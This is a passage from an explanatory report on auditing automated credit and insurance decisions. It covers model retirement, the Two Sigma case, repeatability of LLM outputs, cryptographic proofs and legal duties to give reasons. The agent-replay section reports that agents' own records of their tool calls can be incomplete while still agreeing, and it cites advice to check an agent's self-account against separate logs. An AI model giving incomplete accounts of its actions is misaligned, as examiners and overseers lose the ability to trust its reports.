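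A cloud company that resells a model may also switch customers to a new one. According to Intertwine Systems' *Microsoft Azure OpenAI*, a tracker of supplier changes, Microsoft planned to retire several GPT-4o deployments on 31 March 2026 but to start upgrading customers automatically on 9 March. A firm that had noted only the retirement date could have attributed three weeks of decisions to the wrong model. Suppliers usually return the exact version name with each answer, so firms should store it as well as the alias they requested.

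Once a supplier withdraws a model, a firm can still name the version it used but can no longer run it. OpenAI is scheduled to shut down the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. A US lender that used that version to help refuse a consumer loan in August 2025 has to keep the application until September 2027, nine months after the shutdown. If the lender demonstrated the replacement to an examiner, it would be giving evidence about a different model.

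Other records can disappear along with a model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the date it would shut down its storage for customers' prompts and its tools for testing models. A firm that kept its only copy of a prompt or test result there needed to export it before then.

### The Two Sigma case

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that uses computer models to predict securities prices and decide what to trade for its clients. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order against two of its companies for failing to control changes to those models.

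The models took some of their parameters (adjustable settings) from a database that many employees could edit. According to the order, employees had recognised this weakness by March 2019, but the firm didn't deal with it until August 2023. In the meantime, one of its modellers made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models.

The SEC sued the modeller, Jian Wu, that September. *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu changed at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. Wu allegedly told the firm that the forecasts were unique and received millions of dollars in extra pay. The changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, which cost certain clients at least $165 million. The changes improved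 the returns of other clients' funds, so the firm's total returns would have been a poor guide to whether anything was wrong.

Two Sigma repaid the $165 million, and the two companies agreed to pay civil penalties of $45 million each without admitting or denying the findings. The penalties covered the firm's agreements with departing employees as well as the models, because the SEC found that those agreements had broken a rule that protects whistleblowers.

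Prosecutors also brought criminal charges against Wu. According to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), the indictment alleges that Wu changed the parameters again after the firm uncovered the scheme, to hide the earlier changes. This is a good reason to record changes to model parameters in a log that users can't edit, like the one PIC/S proposes for drug factories.

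The order shows that a regulator may punish a firm for failing to fix a known weakness, and not only the employee who exploited it. It applied the law on investment advisers, so it doesn't set a rule for banks or insurers.

### Choices for bought-in models

A firm that buys a model has four main ways to find out, or at least to prove, what the model was doing.

| Choice | What the firm gets | What it costs |
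|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The same weights until the supplier withdraws them | Delayed improvements, and a forced move later |
| Notice of changes | Time to test a change before it takes effect | Staff to read the notices and run the tests |
| Testing rights | The firm's own evidence about the model | Test cases, expertise and bargaining power |
| Stored outputs | Proof of what the model produced in each case | Storage, and protection of personal data |

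Using a fixed model version only postpones a change, because the provider can withdraw it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. It can also act faster for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic gives at least 60 days, according to its *Model deprecations* page. A bank that needs four months to validate a replacement can't wait for a 60-day notice before it starts.

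Going back to the alias does not help either. In *Clarification needed*, another forum thread, a customer who used the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini asked whether the alias would keep working after the dated version was shut down. OpenAI's list gives the same shutdown date for both. In some cases, developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a withdrawn model. A firm could instead choose a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy indefinitely, but it would have to maintain the hardware and old software needed to run it.

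Imsirovic told the NAIC working group that testing rights and notice of important updates depend on contracts with vendors and can be much harder to obtain than other controls. A small insurer probably has little influence over a large AI company. SR 26-2, which does not cover generative AI, accepts that a bank may not receive a vendor's code or data but still treats validating the vendor's model as important, whether the bank or an outside party does it.

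Stored outputs seem the best value for reviewing a single case. They are cheap, usually need no permission from the supplier, and can still be checked once the model is no longer available. But they can't show how the model would have responded to a corrected income, so a firm making important decisions will also want a fixed version of the model.

An examiner who finds that a supplier's update changed results at one insurer has reason to ask other insurers about it. Imsirovic pointed out that many insurers may rely on the same provider while each sees only its own reliance on it.

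### Approving planned changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the manufacturer can include a plan for such changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

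The plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. For example, the maker of software that finds bleeding on brain scans could plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it detects at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The maker would probably need a new application to have the software look for tumours too. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA recommends that a plan cover only a limited number of specific changes.

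An authorised change plan makes an examiner's work easier because it is approved before the change and specifies the test that the new version must pass. Manufacturers also have to tell users about changes, for instance in a version history, and a new version may need a new device identifier, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Manufacturers can modify an authorised plan, so the examiner also has to check which edition applied.

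A bank could borrow the idea, although its own committee would approve the plan, since US regulators don't approve credit models one by one. The committee might allow staff to set the minimum score anywhere between 600 and 630 if they first test how the change affects different groups of applicants. The move to 620 would then need a test result and a log entry but no new meeting. If the range were too wide, the committee would be approving changes whose effects it had never considered.

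The approach suits changes that the manufacturer controls, but it works much less well for a device built on another company's language model, because the manufacturer can't describe an update that the supplier hasn't announced. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in devices. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists updates to the underlying model among the features that set these devices apart, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* reports that manufacturers may need to monitor that model as well as their own. The FDA's paper asks for comments and sets no requirements. Advance plans are spreading for other AI devices, however, and RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles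 for them.

### When the model stays the same and the use changes

In his August 2026 presentation to the NAIC working group, Imsirovic warned that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment, meaning the model together with its tools, permissions and place in the firm's work. He cited tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which AI models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. When the institute raised the models' computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by 59% without any retraining.

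An insurer can change a system's effect on customers just as much without changing the model. It might approve a language model to summarise claims for adjusters. A few months later, a manager edits the prompt so that each summary ends with a recommendation to pay or deny. Then the IT department lets the system send the denial letters. The NAIC's questionnaire asks for the model's name and version, which would stay the same throughout, even though the system would have gone from support to augmentation to automation.

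Imsirovic thinks companies usually arrive at such arrangements gradually. A pilot works, more people start to use the tool, and the company notices only later that the process around it was never updated. The FDA's discussion paper similarly distinguishes a model from its use. One idea in the paper is that a file about a model could be submitted to the agency, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this would not authorise the model for use in any device. Each device's sponsor would still have to show that the device was safe and effective.

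Requiring a new approval for every edited prompt would be slow and would tempt staff to avoid the process. Imsirovic proposes that firms decide in advance which kinds of change require another review. For a system approved to write summaries, an insurer could let staff correct a spelling mistake in a prompt, but require a new test before the system starts to recommend denials and a new approval before it can send letters. When an examiner reviews a denied claim, the insurer therefore needs an approval that covers what the system was doing on the date of the denial. If it can produce only the original approval for summaries, it has no approval for the system that sent the letter.

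## Running the decision again

Once a bank has the input snapshot and the configuration in force at the time, it can replay the decision. For the applicant who scored 612 points, the replay quickly produces the same score. But if a language model assessed the documents behind a denied insurance claim, a replay may produce different wording or even a different recommendation, although the insurer kept everything it could. Whether that counts as a failed replay depends on how closely the examiner expects the results to match.

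### Four standards of repeatability

The strictest standard is identical output, where every digit or character matches. A looser standard requires only the same decision, so a refused loan must be refused again, but the score or wording can differ. A still looser standard requires the same distribution of decisions over many runs. If a model recommended denying a claim in 90 of 100 test runs in March, it should do so in roughly 90 of 100 in September. The loosest standard is reconstructing the decision from records, which is possible even when the model no longer exists.

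| System | Suitable standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Identical output | It adds up fixed points, so any difference means a record is wrong or missing |
| Machine-learning model | Same decision, and a score within a small stated tolerance | New hardware or software can change the last digits |
| Language model | Same decision, or the same distribution if the firm lets the model choose words at random | The wording can vary without changing the result |
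| Agent that acts over many steps | Reconstruction, plus the same distribution of final decisions as a test of the system | Each step affects the next, and outside data change |

Standards that depend on the type of system can go out of date. AEPROSER told the Financial Stability Board that rules should focus less on particular AI architectures and more on how much opacity an institution can manage. This argument has some merit, since some language models can now meet the strictest standard, as described below. The table is a starting point, and a firm that can meet a stricter standard than the one listed for its type of system should do so.

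The distribution standard is hard to apply in practice because a decision record contains only one run. The insurer can't compare September's distribution with March's unless it ran the test many times in March. Even then, it must allow for chance. A fall from 90 denials in 100 runs to 85 is well within normal variation, but a fall to 70 would be very unlikely if nothing had changed.

An agent is the hardest system to replay because it looks things up and takes actions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which software supplies stored responses. If a March decision is rerun live in September, the agent will fetch the customer's September balance. A controlled replay would supply the March balance, but the agent may make a request it didn't make in March. The firm needs a rule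 for such requests because they have no stored response. It also has to disconnect any tool that changes something, or the replay might pay a claim twice.

### Why a language model's answer can change

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it scores every possible next token, and software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. If "deny" has a probability of 60% and "pay" has 40%, the model will recommend paying the same claim in about four runs out of ten.

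Firms can remove this source of variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Or they can keep the randomness and record the seed, a number from which the software calculates all its random choices. Reusing the seed gives the same choices.

The answer can still change because computers round numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a number has about seven reliable digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition:

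(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the bracket should equal −99,999,999, but the computer can't store that number exactly and rounds it to −100,000,000. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and adding in a different order can slightly change the tokens' scores. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on which token it picked.

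Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, found that the order of the additions varies mainly because batch sizes vary. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and its fastest routines add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. Engineers had often blamed the unpredictable times at which a graphics chip's many processors finish, but He found that the same large multiplication on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result a thousand times in a row. An insurer could get one answer at 3 a.m. and another at noon because the supplier was busier, although no information passes between customers. The insurer can't record this influence because it doesn't see the other requests.

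He also ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a model with 235 billion parameters (weights) and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When Thinking Machines Lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

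### What identical answers cost

The batch-invariant routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, processing 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvements. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, then added modes based on the same idea. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed every other request in its batch and cut the server's output by 56%.

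These modes also don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, September 2026) points out that servers vary more than the batch size. They may also split a long prompt into pieces or reuse calculations from an earlier request. The researchers compared models' raw scores bit by bit under such variations. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations they tested passed every test. With another, Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test, and in the batch-size tests they matched in only 193 to 256 of 296 comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that a mismatch in the raw scores need not change the answer. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved that its scheduling and memory don't affect the scores, under stated assumptions about the hardware and software.

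Making answers independent of the batch has since become faster. The method in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took only 4% to 17% longer per token than the normal settings, while the built-in modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

So a bank that runs its own language model can no longer say that identical answers are impossible or unaffordable. It should still test the deterministic mode on its own model and record the hardware and software versions, because all these methods hold them fixed. A bank that buys access to a supplier's model depends on what the supplier offers.

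### Measurements in financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, summarising client information in a fixed format, and writing database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature (0 or 0.2) 16 times, for 480 runs in total. Two answers counted as the same only if their text was identical.

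| Model | Identical answers about filings, temperature 0 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Consistency also depended on the type of task. Four of the five models wrote identical database queries every time at both temperatures. The figures are rough because there were so few runs, and the 12.5% for GPT-OSS could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%.

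Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated work and that models of about 120 billion parameters do not. The evidence for this seems weak, because they tested only one model of that size, and Horace He had already got 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice as large by changing how the server added numbers. Their standard is also stricter than the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to perform consistently but doesn't require identical wording. And since they measured repeatability and not correctness, as they acknowledge, a bank that followed their advice might choose a model whose answers are more repeatable but less often correct.

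A later experiment, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), looked at decisions instead of wording. In July 2026, Khatchadourian gave 100 invented cases to GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Half were alerts about suspicious transactions and half were problems with financial data. Each model acted as an agent with several tools and handled every case three times. After excluding cases with incomplete records, Khatchadourian calculated how often the runs matched the most common result for the case.

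| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of the tools used | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, what the agent asked them and what they returned | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks. A case counts as 67% if two of three replays agree, so an average of 95% could mean that about one case in seven had a replay with a different decision.

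The differences between paths can be trivial, such as two lookups in the opposite order, but not always. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in three runs and each time decided to escalate a data problem to a person. In two runs, its search of past fixes found a record of 50 similar cases. In the other, it searched with a slightly different phrase and found nothing. The same decision therefore had different evidence behind it, and an examiner who reads only one run's record could misjudge what supports such decisions.

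Replays can also agree because the records all have the same gap. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and then deleted all the calls. The records still agreed perfectly. A check for the tools that the task required exposed half of the incomplete records, and a comparison with a separate log from the software that ran the tools exposed all of them. An examiner who has to reconstruct an agent's decision should therefore ask for that separate log. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends treating an agent's own account of what it did as a claim to test against separate records.

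### Reporting how stable a decision is

If each replay of a case has a 3% chance of flipping the decision, the chance that 20 replays all agree with the original is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. A firm that runs 20 replays will see at least one flip almost half the time, while a firm that runs only one will probably see none. If both report only whether the decision repeated, the more careful firm is more likely to look worse.

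Twenty matching replays rule out only a flip rate of 14% or more, with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for clean files. To rule out a rate of 3% or more, a firm needs 99 matching replays. The calculation assumes that the replays are independent, so a firm shouldn't run them all during one quiet night, when the batches are small.

An average over many cases can hide which decisions are unstable. Suppose a bank replays 1,000 loan decisions 20 times each, and 3% of the replays reverse the original decision. This could happen in at least two ways. Every decision may have a 3% chance of flipping, in which case all 20 replays will agree for about 540 decisions. Or 940 decisions may never flip, and the other 60 may flip half the time. Chance in effect decided those 60 applications, and the bank should send them to a reviewer. It can only find them if it reports the results case by case.

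A useful report states how many replays the firm ran for each case, over what period, what had to match, and how many replays failed to produce a usable answer. These failures are easy to overlook. In the earlier experiments that Khatchadourian analysed, software recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't read the model's answer, so several unreadable answers would have looked like perfect agreement.

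The report should also include every run. An insurer that wants to deny a claim could keep asking the model until it recommends denial. If the model recommends denial 20% of the time, the insurer has an 89% chance of getting at least one denial in ten attempts. The stored answer would be genuine, and only a log of every attempt would show that the insurer had kept asking.

### Committing to a rule in advance

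Computer scientists and lawyers considered this kind of manipulation long before firms used language models to assess claims. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) explains how an organisation can prove that it applied the same procedure to everyone, even if the rule is secret. A tax office, for example, can't publish how it selects returns for audit, because tax evaders would adapt.

Their first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A program takes the rule and produces a short code, similar to a hash, and an opening key. The organisation publishes the code, which reveals nothing about the rule, and keeps the key. In a later dispute, it gives the rule and the key to a court or regulator, which can check that they match the code. A bank that committed to its scorecard on 1 March couldn't have invented it in response to a complaint made after that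 date.

The second tool handles random choices, as in the US lottery for diversity visas. With an ordinary random number generator, officials could rerun the draw until a friend won, and nobody could prove it from the program. Kroll and colleagues propose calculating every random choice from one recorded seed that nobody controls. The seed could combine a number the applicant chooses, a number the office committed to in advance, and an identifier such as the applicant's social security number. Anyone with the seed, the program and the inputs can then repeat the draw.

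Rerunning a decision with the same seed reproduces it only if the seed captures all the randomness. On a shared server, a language model's answer also depends on the batch in which the request is processed, so the firm would need both a recorded seed and a deterministic mode.

The third tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing why. The bank makes separate commitments to its rule, the applicant's data and the decision. It then proves that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives the committed decision. The public can check the proof without seeing the scorecard or the applicant's income.

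An organisation can still commit to a meaningless file, or destroy the opening key when a regulator asks for it. The regulator would then know that something was wrong, but not what it was. A bank could also commit to ten different rules and later open the most convenient one, so a regulator should receive each commitment when the bank makes it, with the date the rule takes effect.

Applying the same rule to everyone doesn't make the rule fair. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often originates in society, not in the code. Kroll and colleagues accept that a program can perfectly match an unlawful specification. They suggest a proof could also show that an applicant's score would have been the same if their sex had been different. But a rule could pass that test and still disadvantage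 women by using something closely related to sex, such as years of part-time work.

### Proofs for large models

An examiner can repeat a scorecard's calculation by hand, so the bank has little need for a cryptographic proof of it. Proofs are potentially more useful for a large model that a bank rents from a supplier, because neither the bank nor the examiner can see the model's weights. Until recently, proofs took too long to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a much faster method that gives a weaker guarantee because it checks only a sample of the calculation.

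*Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) describes a system that proves a 32-billion-parameter model's run of 4,096 tokens, or a few thousand words, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but costs about 6.4 cents. A bank with 40,000 such decisions a year would need about $2,600 and 43 days of computing on one card to prove them all, and nearly six terabytes to store the proofs.

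One of the main difficulties is that Sable changes the model slightly, by replacing its ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic so that rounding can't vary. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test text. The bank would have to use the whole-number version for its actual decisions, because a proof about that version doesn't apply to the original. Another difficulty is that Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public.

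Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and has proved runs of a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve's proof covers only one token by default, the most likely next one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but a reply that somebody had cut short would still pass. An insurer could therefore lose the last paragraph of a medical summary, including the sentence that calls a tumour benign, and still have a valid proof. A further design, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), is meant for the services that AI companies sell to businesses.

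In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) concluded that such proofs still needed research and development, and that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. It also said they cost far too much to be commercially viable. The November results suggest this was too pessimistic for models with public weights, but a bank that rents a model probably still can't get a proof with each answer.

Even a proof that took little computing would not help with many of the problems an examiner finds. If the system received the wrong income for an applicant, such as $1,300, the proof would confirm only that the model processed $1,300 correctly. An examiner can usually demand to see a bank's rule in confidence, so hiding the rule matters more when the bank wants to convince the applicant or the public.

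### The comparison with people

A bank may object that nobody expects a loan officer to repeat a judgement exactly, and there is evidence that people often don't. In a 2007 study by Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen, seven experienced software professionals estimated how long various tasks would take, including six tasks that they estimated twice. Each person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. People also disagree with each other. *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurer that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Two underwriters' premiums for the same case typically differed by 55% of their average.

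Firms have a good argument for relying on reconstruction. If an examiner accepts a loan officer's decision on the basis of a clear file, it seems unfair to reject a language model's assessment only because a replay words it differently. Firms should still measure how much the model varies. They can't test a loan officer a hundred times on the same case because the officer would remember it, but a model can process the case a hundred times cheaply and without any memory of earlier runs. An unstable model may also affect every applicant near the minimum score, whereas an officer who judges poorly one morning affects only a few.

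A bank that wants to compare the consistency of its model with that of its officers should measure both. It could give 200 old files to a second officer who doesn't know the original decisions, and run the same files through the model again. If the two officers disagree on 20 files and the model's decision changes on six, the bank can fairly say that the model is more consistent.

But a decision can be repeatable and still be wrong. The Robodebt calculation would have produced the same false debts every time. A deterministic mode can also hide a doubtful decision. If a model gives "deny" a 51% probability and "pay" 49%, random sampling would reveal the uncertainty after a few replays, but at temperature zero the model recommends denial every time. To find out how fragile the recommendation is, the insurer has to check the probabilities, if the supplier provides them, or rerun the case after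 changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the attached documents.

### What a replay proves

A successful replay proves that the stored input and configuration are enough to produce the stored output. The more detailed the output, the more strongly the replay confirms that the bank used them. A different version of the model would rarely produce the same 300-word assessment or the same risk estimate to six decimal places, but it could easily produce the same yes or no. In the study of the Catalan prison tool, two comparable models gave the same answer for 91% of people. A replay that matches only the original refusal is therefore weak evidence of which version the bank used in March.

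A successful replay can't show that the income was correct, that the rule was lawful, that the bank didn't discard earlier runs, or that the loan officer read the result.

The meaning of a failed replay depends on the system. With a scorecard, it means the bank has recorded something incorrectly, lost something or changed it. The bank can often find the cause by changing one part at a time. For example, if the decision record names version 5 of the model, but version 5 gives 615 points and version 4 gives the 626 on file, the record probably names the wrong version. Until the bank finds the cause, the examiner has grounds for a finding about its records but no proof that anyone tampered with them.

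One failed replay of a language model on a shared server proves almost nothing, but an examiner can learn more from 100. If 40 of them recommend denying the claim and 60 recommend paying it, the insurer's record of a denial may well be genuine, but the claimant's result depended partly on chance, and the examiner should ask whether a reviewer considered the claim independently. If none recommends denial, the insurer's record is probably incomplete or lists the wrong configuration, because a model that recommended denial even 3% of the time would produce no denials in 100 replays less than one time in twenty.

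If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the examiner cannot run the decision again. This should not count as a failed replay, since nobody knows what the result would have been. The examiner can still reconstruct the decision if the insurer kept the prompt, the retrieved passages and the model's answer.

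## Checking whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Replaying the first applicant's refusal gives a score of 612 every time, but this can't show whether the bank gave her the real reason. The model produced only the score. An employee or another program wrote the refusal letter, which cites a short credit history. To check that reason, the examiner has to find out what lowered the score and compare that with the letter.

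### Cause, explanation and justification

Roughly, an input or setting caused an output if changing it would have changed the output. The causes of this refusal include the incorrect income figure of $1,300 and the minimum score, which the bank had raised the day before. An explanation is an understandable account of the causes, so it has to leave things out. A legal justification is the ground that permits the decision, such as a lender's freedom to refuse people who earn too little to repay.

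A decision can have one of these without the others. If a bank's model subtracts points from divorced applicants, the bank can explain a refusal accurately and still have no justification for it. In the first applicant's case, a short credit history would have been a lawful ground for refusal, but it had little effect on the score. The Chenery rule, which holds US agencies to the grounds they gave for a decision, doesn't bind private firms. Firms have other duties to give their real reasons, which vary by country and kind of decision.

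An accurate letter also helps correct errors. A woman who earns $3,100 a month and reads that her income was too low will probably call the bank. If she reads that her credit history is too short, she will probably just wait for it to get longer.

### The duty to give reasons in US credit law

Regulation B requires a lender that refuses someone consumer credit to give the specific, principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to write that she failed to reach the qualifying score. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the rules on consumer lending, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it puzzling. But it need not explain how a factor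 counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

The reasons must also come from the stage where the application failed. If the applicant failed on the model's score, the reasons must be factors in that score. If the applicant passed the model and a loan officer then refused, they must be factors the officer reviewed. If the score was inconclusive and an officer then refused, they must come from both stages.

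Another US law requires lenders that used a credit score to tell the applicant the main factors that lowered it. Under the CFPB commentary, this list doesn't count as the reasons for the refusal. The first applicant's letter could have gone wrong if the credit bureau listed a short history as a weakness in its own score and the bank's software copied that into the letter, although the bank's model marked her down mainly for her income.

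The bureau also issued two circulars about AI. In the first, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), it said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), covered lenders that tick a reason on the bureau's sample form even though it doesn't fit. For example, if a model marked an applicant down for her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, objected that the bureau was contradicting the law it claimed to explain.

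The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In its notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new circular from May 2026 that takes much the same position as the old ones, but it is unconfirmed whether the bureau has issued a replacement. An examiner can criticise the first applicant's letter without any of these documents, because Regulation B and its commentary already require the actual reasons.

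Regulation B changed in July 2026. None of the three main changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns the reasons lenders give, but in one of them the CFPB removed the provisions that let people challenge a policy for its unequal results alone. Hosie, Johnson and Yarows (2026), in *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month*, think lenders may now face discrimination claims under this law only where there is evidence of intentional bias. If so, evidence of what a lender actually considered will matter more.

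Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that banks there will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. The first applicant would then see the $1,300. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection.

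US insurers generally have to explain a denied claim by citing the policy and the facts. But when a compliance officer closes a fraud alert, nobody receives a letter explaining why, so the only stated reasons are in the bank's own file.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a firm makes a decision solely by automated means that significantly affects them. The leading case on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

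A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it answered that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court that heard the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false, since it contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

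The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had arrived at the assessment that lost her the contract, not just the more favorable score it had sent her. A company must explain even a complicated method, but a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because few people could understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result.

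A short, clear explanation is useful to CK, but she can't easily tell whether it is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor and a year's worth of scores, so that CK could check the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require this. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority can also demand all the information it needs for its work, so it can check the explanation even if CK can't.

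The right covers only decisions without real human involvement, but a bank can't always avoid it by having an employee confirm the result. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority found that a consumer had lost an energy contract because of a credit agency's unlawful automated scoring and ordered extensive disclosure, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*.

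Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a person made the final choice. Someone who believes such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amendments of that summer postponed only some obligations. It is unclear whether Article 86 was postponed, because it concerns high-risk systems, whose main rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but is in a different chapter of the Act from those rules.

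### The Hamburg fine

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 over credit card applications. The company's software had refused several customers without human involvement, although they had good credit. When the customers asked why, the company's answers did not meet GDPR requirements, according to the authority's announcement, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process.

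The fine was for failing to explain the refusals. The announcement contains no finding that they were unlawful. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, said a firm whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons to them in terms they understand. Berlin's authority had earlier fined a bank €300,000 in a similar case, as IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports.

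### Dividing a score among its inputs

A firm can read the real reasons for a decision directly from a scorecard, but a complex model produces only a total score. Feature attribution methods compare that score with the score of a reference case, called the baseline, and divide the difference among the inputs.

The best-known method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share a group's winnings fairly among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from the baseline and replaces its values with the applicant's, one input at a time. The effect of an input can depend on which others have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order:

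φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum covers every group S of inputs that doesn't include i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in score when input i is then switched to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The contributions always add up to the applicant's score minus the baseline's.

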